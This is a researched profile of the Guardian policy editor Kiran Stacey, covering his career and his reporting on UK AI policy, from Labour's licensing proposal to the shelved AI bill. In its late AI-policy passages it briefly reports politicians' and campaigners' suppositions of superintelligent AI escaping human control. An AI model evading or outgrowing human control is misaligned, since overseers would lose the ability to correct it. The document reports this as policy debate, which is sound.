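# Kiran Stacey: career at the Financial Times and the Guardian, and reporting on AI policy

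## The Financial Times years, 2008 to 2022

Kiran Stacey is a British journalist and the policy editor of the Guardian, according to *Kiran Stacey*, a profile by the communications agency Bridgehead. Before joining the Guardian, he spent 14 years at the Financial Times, where his last post was Washington correspondent.

A correspondent is a reporter responsible for a particular place or subject, and a beat is the subject or institution a reporter regularly covers. Evidence for a reporter's career includes bylines, which name an article's writer, and trade notices, which are short items in the industry press announcing job changes. A byline links a reporter to one subject on one date, so it takes many to establish a beat. A trade notice can confirm a move between employers but tends to be vague about earlier posts. Profiles and podcast credits give a job title but often not its start date.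 These sources don't show why a reporter took a job or why an editor offered it.

Stacey's departure from the Financial Times is the best-documented event of this period. *FT's Stacy departing for The Guardian*, by Roush, announced it on the business journalism website Talking Biz News and misspelled the surname. The notice quotes Stacey's farewell on Twitter, which described 14 years at the paper "from the day that Lehman Brothers went bust to this week's midterm elections". Lehman, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the US midterms 14 years later were on 8 November 2022. Roush gives the last working day as a Friday, presumably 11 November.

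These dates are inferred from a tweet. The years are fairly certain, since the length of service is consistent with the two events. The exact starting day is less certain, because Stacey may have rounded it to the Lehman collapse, which makes a good opening for a farewell.

For the period in between, Roush lists a post as energy correspondent and work in New Delhi and London, but does not date these, put them in order or say which city the energy job was in. Roush mentions no post at Westminster, the seat of the British parliament, but the London work could have included one, so the notice does not settle whether Stacey covered British politics for the Financial Times.

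Stacey's work in Washington included reporting on technology companies and competition law. On 10 August 2021, Stacey (2021) wrote in the Financial Times about Lina Khan, the 32-year-old academic whom President Joe Biden had appointed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator. Two days later, the website PYMNTS published the opening of *Washington vs Big Tech* under Stacey's byline.

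The report begins in 1914, when President Woodrow Wilson set up the FTC after the government had broken up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Wilson gave the regulator the power to write competition rules and enforce them. Stacey wrote that many progressives thought it had since failed in its main task, and that they pointed to the size of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Khan responded by changing how the regulator worked. She had begun by rescinding policies that limited the FTC's legal powers, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, also titled *Washington vs Big Tech*. Two earlier Democratic administrations had introduced those policies to give businesses more certainty about when the regulator might act. Khan was also challenging the view, held by both parties for decades, that companies may grow as large and powerful as they like as long as they do not harm consumers.

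The article also covered what might stop Khan. Because of years of cuts to the FTC's budget and staff, some people doubted that it could write new competition rules and rewrite its merger guidelines at the same time. The FTC also had to decide within weeks whether to refile a case against Facebook, with a new explanation of why the company counted as a monopoly. The case could have led to Facebook's break-up, and many observers saw it as the first outside test of Khan's leadership. The praise and doubts in the Benton Institute summary come largely from supporters, critics and observers, so the article is poor evidence of Stacey's own opinion of Khan or of large technology companies.

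One report shows that Stacey's Washington job included technology policy, but not how much of the job it took up. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the Trump administration put on a trade blacklist in 2019, would have been another natural subject for a Washington correspondent. An NZ Herald account of that decision has no byline, but its opening matches a South China Morning Post article by Jodi Xu Klein. The credit for *Inside Donald Trump’s blacklisting of Huawei* therefore belongs to Klein, and the piece is not evidence that Stacey covered the company. The Benton Institute summary of the Khan report describes a dispute about market power and does not mention artificial intelligence.

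## Posts and beats at the Guardian since 2022

At the Guardian, Stacey has reported on British politics, first as political correspondent and later as policy editor. A political correspondent covers the government, parliament and the parties, usually from Westminster. On British newspapers, the "editor" of a subject is often its senior reporter rather than someone who edits other people's copy, so a policy editor presumably spends more time on what a government does and less on which politicians are gaining or losing influence.

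### The change of title

Dated podcast descriptions are the best evidence for when Stacey's title changed, and they suggest that Stacey went from political correspondent to policy editor between 17 July and 27 August 2025. The description of the Guardian's *The budget*, an episode from 30 October 2024, has "political correspondent Kiran Stacey". *Podcast appearances and mentions of kiran stacey*, ivy.fm's index of podcast episodes, has the same title on 5 June, 11 June, 9 July and 17 July 2025, then "policy editor" on 27 August. Stacey appeared in four episodes between the last two dates, but their descriptions give only names.

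The Guardian therefore started using the new title in public within a 41-day window. The appointment itself could fall outside that window, since a producer may keep using an old title for a while, and a newspaper can agree a promotion before it takes effect. No announcement of the appointment is known, although the trade press had reported Stacey's departure from the Financial Times.

Later credits give Stacey the same title as the August one. The byline on the June 2026 Guardian article *What will 'change' look like if Andy Burnham becomes prime minister?* includes the words "Policy editor", and the Guardian's *Politics Weekly UK* page on Apple Podcasts also used that title that year.

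### Podcasts

Stacey is a regular voice on *Politics Weekly*, the Guardian's podcast on British politics, usually alongside Pippa Crerar, the paper's political editor. The two have worked together on it since at least 28 October 2024, when the Guardian's *Can Rachel Reeves deliver a historic Labour budget?* (2024) previewed the budget. By July 2025, an episode description called Stacey a "fellow host", and the Guardian's *Politics Weekly UK* listing for 2026 names three presenters: Stacey, Crerar and the columnist John Harris.

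The 50 most recent episodes that ivy.fm lists for Stacey run from 17 April to 19 November 2025. Of these, 46 are from *Politics Weekly*, or about three every two weeks, and Crerar features in 34 of those. Three are from *Today in Focus*, the Guardian's daily news podcast, and one is a guest appearance elsewhere. ivy.fm lists 184 episodes on 18 podcasts in total, but that figure covers "mentions" as well as appearances, so it may include programmes on which somebody only named Stacey.

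Stacey's role varies from episode to episode, as it did during coverage of a Labour revolt over welfare in summer 2025. The government wanted to cut disability payments, and more than 100 of its own MPs were threatening to rebel. On 25 June Stacey interviewed Labour's Rebecca Long-Bailey and the Guardian journalist Heather Stewart about whether the prime minister, Keir Starmer, might have to retreat. Five days later Stacey and Crerar discussed how the government had been forced to backtrack. On 2 July, with parliament voting on the cuts, Helen Pidd interviewed Stacey on *Today in Focus*.

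Stacey has also repeatedly covered Britain's relations with the European Union. Stacey and Crerar discussed the new UK-EU deal on 19 May 2025, after fishing had again been a sticking point in the talks. Three days later Stacey was the guest on *Inside Briefing*, a podcast from the Institute for Government think tank, to "dig into the detail" of the agreement, according to the institute's *The art of the Brexit deal*. For the tenth anniversary of the Brexit referendum, in June 2026, Stacey made a 46-minute oral history from interviews with leading figures on both sides, according to the Guardian's *Politics Weekly UK* episode list.

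In November 2025 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced plans to tighten the asylum system, and Stacey covered them in two episodes in three days. In the first, Stacey and Crerar discussed the plans. In the second, Harris asked what was happening behind the scenes after Labour MPs reacted angrily, and whether the policies would be watered down.

Stacey again appeared both before and after the budget the following week. The Guardian's *A make-or-break week for the UK government* (2025) previewed the budget and covered how talks over a peace plan for Ukraine had unfolded in Johannesburg, where Stacey had just travelled with Starmer. Two days later, Stacey discussed the reaction with Harris and Crerar in the Guardian's *The budget*.

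The new title had no obvious effect on these programmes. Stacey discussed immigration, welfare, housebuilding and defence before August 2025, and much the same subjects afterwards. Only one of the 50 descriptions mentions artificial intelligence, for a January 2026 episode about an investigation by Ofcom, the media regulator, into the social network X over its AI tool Grok. The descriptions are only a few sentences each, so AI may have come up in passing in other episodes.

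### The stories of summer 2026

Stacey's automatically compiled page on journalist.net lists 37 Guardian entries from summer 2026, with six from June, 28 from July and three from August. The total falls to 36 without a duplicate entry for a programme about Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, which appears twice under almost identical headlines.

A change of prime minister dominated the period. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, took over on 20 July. The table lists each entry under one main subject, based on its headline and summary.

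| Main subject | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending | 9 | A £4.7bn gap in Starmer's defence plan |
| Burnham's economic and devolution plans | 7 | Public control of water and energy |
| Change of prime minister | 6 | Lobbying for cabinet jobs |
| Party funding and Farage | 5 | Tighter rules on political donations |
| Housing and homelessness | 2 | Affordable homes in rural England |
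| AI and technology policy | 2 | The plan to abolish the technology department |
| Social care | 1 | Immigration rules for care workers |
| Other | 4 | Ministers' phone numbers found online |
| **Total** | **36** | |

A quarter of the list is about defence. On 11 June, before the first of these entries, Stacey went on the podcast to discuss the resignation of the defence secretary, John Healey, who thought Starmer's military spending plans were inadequate. Starmer published the plan on 30 June. According to the listing's summaries, the £298bn plan took money from road, housing and energy projects to give defence an extra £15bn by 2030, but £4.7bn of its cost was unfunded.

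Starmer first warned his successor, Burnham, not to borrow for defence. Within days he suggested that Burnham do so, arguing that the government had £22bn of headroom, the margin by which it expected to meet its own borrowing rules. Economists replied that the Iran war had already reduced the room for borrowing. Another article reported research by the Transition Security Project, which estimated that moving the money would eliminate nearly 20,000 jobs and create 10,000. Burnham then appointed Healey, who had resigned over the plan, as chancellor, which made him responsible for funding it.

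Few people had expected that appointment. According to an earlier entry in the listing, Burnham was expected to pick Mahmood. According to a later one, allies of Mahmood, Ed Miliband and the outgoing chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had all lobbied for their candidates without success. Reporters on this beat depend heavily on what politicians' allies tell them. Four days before Burnham took office, there were still rumours that he was undecided.

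The entries on Burnham's plans better fit the title of policy editor. One examined what "public control" of utilities might mean in practice. Thames Water was in financial trouble, and Burnham had to decide early whether to put it into special administration, a form of insolvency that keeps an essential service running. That could lead to public ownership, but also to lawsuits from the company's main creditors. On energy, industry figures argued that the state should take over only failing utilities. Another entry set out a proposal by JP Spencer, of the group ThinkLabour, to give English mayors power over social care, childcare and skills.

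The housing and social care stories also concern the details of rules. Developers of medium-sized sites have to include some affordable homes, and ministers were considering letting them pay money instead. Stacey's article reported an analysis estimating that rural England could lose 32,000 affordable homes over a decade as a result. The social care story was about a proposal to double the time that migrants must wait for permanent residence. Burnham was considering exempting hundreds of thousands of care workers already in the country.

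On party funding, Stacey more often followed up news that others had broken. The Sunday Times had reported that Farage received extensive support from George Cottrell, a convicted fraudster, before becoming an MP. The parliamentary standards commissioner was already investigating a £5m gift to Farage from the cryptocurrency billionaire Christopher Harborne. Farage denied wrongdoing. Three of the five entries in this group deal with the gifts, one with the government's plans for stricter donation rules, and one with Farage's decision to resign his seat and stand again.

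Sorting the stories differently would change the totals. Many of the defence stories are also about what Starmer was leaving to Burnham, and counting every entry that mentions Burnham in the headline or summary would put 26 of the 36 under the change of prime minister. The AI total would change less, rising from two to three if it included an article on the challenges awaiting Burnham, which mentioned AI policy alongside welfare, immigration, North Sea energy and many other issues.

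The count is a poor guide to Stacey's normal workload, though. The listing covers only about six weeks, even though its labels show three months. The Guardian released one of the podcasts near the bottom on 29 June and the one near the top on 10 August. For much of that time a new prime minister was choosing a cabinet, which would leave almost any political reporter less time for slower subjects. The share of AI stories might have been higher or lower in a quieter summer.

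Not every entry is an article that Stacey wrote. At least seven are podcasts or similar programmes, including a repeat of an episode in which Stacey and Crerar discussed Crerar's interview with Burnham on Gaza. Another entry is a live blog covering a whole day in politics. The listing omits bylines, so it does not show which of the written stories Stacey wrote alone and which were joint work.

Bridgehead's profile puts "Adult social care & reform" beside Stacey's name, although only one of the 36 entries in the table is on that subject. This is because Bridgehead searches the news for only four topics: adult social care, learning disability and autism, children's health, and assisted dying. A story about defence or AI would not count unless it also touched on one of these. The people Bridgehead finds quoted in Stacey's articles include Amy Orben and Jonathan Haidt, academics known for their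 work on young people and social media, and the online safety campaigner Ian Russell. Some of the articles were therefore probably about children's lives online, a subject missing from the summer listing.

Stacey was still covering the Burnham government that autumn. In late August Stacey appeared on *Inside Briefing* for a second time, in the Institute for Government's episode *Totally Rewired*, which reviewed Burnham's first month and asked whether the plans for devolution and social care made sense. On 28 September Stacey and Crerar interviewed the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, at the Labour conference in Liverpool, according to the *Guardian Politics Weekly* episode list. The most recent article Bridgehead had found was from 8 October 2026. Its profile, which has a chart running into November, still listed Stacey as policy editor.

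## How AI policy entered the reporting

Stacey had been covering AI for three years by summer 2026, though it took up little of his time that summer. His earliest known AI story appeared in the Guardian on 5 June 2023, about seven months after he joined the paper. Like the stories that followed, it was as much about party politics as about technology.

### Powell's licensing proposal

In the June 2023 story, a Guardian exclusive, Lucy Powell, the Labour opposition's spokesperson on digital policy, said companies should need a licence to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She gave medicines and nuclear power as examples of how this could work, since both are already overseen by arm's-length bodies (public regulators that operate separately from ministers). She was most worried that no rules covered how companies built, managed or controlled the models,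 even though the models could be used in a wide range of other tools.

Cyber Daily covered the story for Australian readers in *AI development should require a license, says UK's Labour Party*. In the US, Kliegman covered it for Fox News in *AI should require license like medical, nuclear work on advanced tools*. Both articles used the quotations Powell had given the Guardian, so they show that the story spread abroad but do not independently confirm it.

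Powell did that herself when she defended the idea on the BBC radio programme *World at One*. In the Spectator article *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, Hardman thought the interview went badly. Labour was calling the government's AI strategy "already out of date", but Hardman wrote that Powell did not sound fully up to date either. The presenter, Sarah Montague, also pressed Powell on Labour's own record. Hardman wanted the opposition to offer more of a narrative than a promise to do the same job better. This criticism concerned how Labour was selling its policy and left open whether licensing would have worked.

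Five months later Labour settled on a policy that looks milder. It promised to require companies to report to the government before training models above a certain capability level, and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). These rules would have been binding, but a duty to report mainly gives the government advance warning, whereas a regulator can refuse a licence.

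### The Bletchley summit

Labour made that promise on 2 November 2023, the second day of the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just said that he would not "rush" to regulate AI.

Stacey wrote two reports on the first day with Dan Milmo, who covers technology for the Guardian. One of them, *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023), appeared in the next day's paper. They reported that 28 governments, including those of the US and China, had signed the Bletchley declaration. The governments agreed that AI could pose a catastrophic risk to humanity and that they would work together on safety research. Sunak called the agreement "quite incredible".

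The warning of catastrophe came from the governments, but Stacey and Milmo also saw signs that the US and Britain were competing to lead on new rules. Fortune (2023) doubted that either country had lost out, because the White House had stressed that its new AI safety institute would work with the British one. Cooperation with China also had limits. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate" for Chinese representatives to join some sessions.

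The summit ended at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, where Sunak spent 40 minutes in conversation with Elon Musk, the owner of X. Stacey was the sole author of a news analysis of the event. *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host* (Stacey, 2023) reported that officials had "crowed for days" about getting the world's richest man to attend. They had advertised a fireside chat, but Sunak took off his jacket, leaned forward and played the "eager chatshow host", asking Musk questions for 25 minutes about the summit and AI in general.

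The Guardian newsletter *Sunak, Musk and AI* quoted the passage and credited it to Stacey. It also noted that Musk had repeated a call for a "third party referee" for AI, so the conversation did touch on regulation.

Of Stacey's known AI pieces, this one gives his own opinion most clearly. But that opinion is about how Sunak and his officials behaved around a celebrity, and it does not show whether Stacey thinks AI is dangerous or how he would regulate it. His news stories do not show this either, because their strongest claims come from the politicians he was reporting on.

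Others reacted the same way to the Musk event. The description of a Financial Times podcast episode from that week, *The Rishi Sunak and Elon Musk show*, also presents Sunak as a chat show host. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary on the summit from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, called the interview a "silly decision" that would give political sketch-writers material for years, but called the summit "a very good idea" and praised how the government had run it.

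The Institute for Government was also more favourable. Gill argued in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could justifiably claim some successes, even if voters were unlikely to notice. Kamala Harris (then US vice-president), Ursula von der Leyen (president of the European Commission) and the heads of leading AI companies had attended. Sunak also seemed to have avoided a row over inviting China.

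Gill and Stacey could both be right, because Gill was assessing a two-day diplomatic meeting and Stacey a single conversation held after it. But they differ over Musk. Gill listed Musk's attendance among the summit's achievements and cited his remark that China's involvement was "essential", while Stacey treated the officials' pride in attracting him as faintly ridiculous.

### The delayed AI bill

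Labour won the general election of July 2024 and could now carry out its promise. In the King's speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. In a lawyer's commentary from the same day, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, Bond wrote that the party's overall approach was still unclear. The planned law became known as the AI bill.

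Eleni Courea, not Stacey, wrote the Guardian's first story about the AI bill's delay. Her exclusive of 24 February 2025, on which she had the sole byline, is listed in an online index as *UK Delays Plans to Regulate AI as Ministers Seek Alignment* (2025). A Labour source had told the paper that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They also wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration, which opposed regulation. The government had been expected to publish the bill before Christmas, but three Labour sources now said it would not appear until the summer at the earliest, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) saw the delay as part of a wider shift towards the US position, since Britain had also just declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

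On 7 June 2025 Courea and Stacey reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year, and the financial news service TheFly credited both reporters when it relayed the story. The government had originally planned to introduce a short bill within months of the election that would have made companies hand over their large language models for testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Tech Monitor's account of the Guardian's story, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. It would not be ready before the next King's speech, which the Guardian's sources thought could come in May 2026.

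In February, sources said the government had delayed the bill to wait for Washington, and in June they said it was writing a bigger one. The second reason is plausible because a bigger bill takes longer, but ministers may still have been worried about the Americans. These accounts came largely from unnamed people inside Labour, so they are better evidence of what the party was prepared to tell reporters than of why it delayed the bill.

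The forecast proved correct. Sixteen months later there was still no bill, and Britain had a new prime minister and no technology department.

### Cooper's warning and the end of the technology department

Two AI stories from July 2026 are among the summer entries counted earlier, and Stacey may have written either of them with a colleague.

One article, The Guardian's *AI poses 'Hiroshima'-style threat to humanity without global rules, says Cooper*, was based on an interview with the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, and labelled "Exclusive". Cooper urged countries including the US and China to agree international rules, and predicted that AI would dominate foreign policy for the next two years. The article came out around 6 July, the date of *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

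The interview was exclusive, but Cooper had also made the argument in an essay for the think tank Chatham House, which Bloomberg had reported on too, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*. The essay's point was partly about timing. Cooper wrote, in a passage quoted by the news site GMX, that countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after seeing what one had done to Hiroshima, and that the world could not afford to wait for an AI equivalent. The Guardian's headline and opening presented this as a warning about the size of the threat, which is a fair reading given the choice of Hiroshima as a comparison, but blunter than the sentence in the essay.

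Other politicians were moving toward the same position. By the end of the month, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reported growing support in London for such recognition.

Stacey's other story covered the backlash to Andy Burnham's plan to abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. MPs, civil servants and technology leaders feared that the plan would delay work on AI and weaken ministers' oversight of it, and some in the industry still hoped Burnham would change his mind. A week before Burnham took office, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had suggested that he might be less vocal about technology than Keir Starmer had been.

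The Financial Times also covered the story. A Labour source had told the paper that the department was not "firing on all cylinders" and that its work "needs to be mainstreamed", according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*.

Burnham went ahead, and Downing Street confirmed on his first day in office that the department would merge with the business department, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Powell, whose licensing idea Stacey had reported three years earlier, joined the cabinet the same day with responsibility for schools and universities. Dunlop, of the Institute for Government, wrote that the department's functions actually went to three places, and called the break-up an example of government short-termism. In the House of Lords, one peer called the change a "phenomenal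 waste of time" and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*.

The fear about ministerial oversight looks less justified in hindsight. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, left the government, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stayed. Narayan now works across the enlarged business department and the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*. Raconteur called this the highest position AI had ever had in a British government, but said it was contradictory to abolish the ministry responsible for AI on the same day. It is harder to tell whether the merger has slowed the government's work on AI.

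Narayan has shown little enthusiasm for the AI bill. At the Labour conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reported on 8 October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He was answering calls for a law against superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned it, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quoted, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

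The government appears not to have introduced an AI bill by early December 2026, more than two years after the King's speech that promised legislation. Burnham has put more emphasis on international rules. He told his party conference that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to work towards a global code on AI. His language has since become more urgent. He has warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

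Some campaigners think the government has been too slow. In *Andy Burnham's Government Must Start Putting People Before AI Firms*, Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch accused successive governments of putting off meaningful action. The article followed an apparently AI-enabled cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that left millions of people unable to use their benefit and pension accounts for nearly a week.

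### Why Stacey began covering AI

Stacey most likely began covering AI through politics, since a political correspondent would have had to write about it once ministers and parties began making policy on it. Stacey has made no known public statement about the reasons, so the evidence has to come from the stories and their timing.

Stacey's first known AI story dates from the few weeks in which the government was rethinking its position on AI and the opposition was trying to get ahead of it. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that proposed light regulation to attract AI companies. By 26 May the Guardian had reported that Sunak might tighten the rules, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI*. Powell made her licensing proposal ten days later. A week after that Sunak gave a speech about "safe AI", which Hayward (2023),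 in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, found more wary of the technology's dangers than his earlier statements. Hayward and Hardman were also political writers, for the New Statesman and the Spectator, so the subject was reaching Westminster reporters generally.

Stacey's AI news came from an opposition spokesperson, a summit of governments, people inside Labour, a foreign secretary and the critics of a Whitehall reorganisation. None of the stories is mainly about a new model or a piece of research. Stacey wrote the reports from Bletchley, where technology companies were among the main guests, with a technology journalist.

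This evidence is limited to a few known stories, most of which came to light because other outlets repeated them. Outlets are more likely to repeat a minister's warning than a routine article about a software company, so Stacey may also have written less political AI stories that they did not pick up.

Stacey's experience could also have played a part. He had reported on the regulation of technology companies from Washington, and an editor might well have thought of him when AI became a political story. The politics explains why there were AI stories to write, and his experience would help explain why he got them rather than a colleague. But the Guardian did not reserve the subject for him, since Courea broke the news of the AI bill's first delay without him. His promotion to policy editor cannot be the cause, because he had been writing about AI for two years before the title first appeared.
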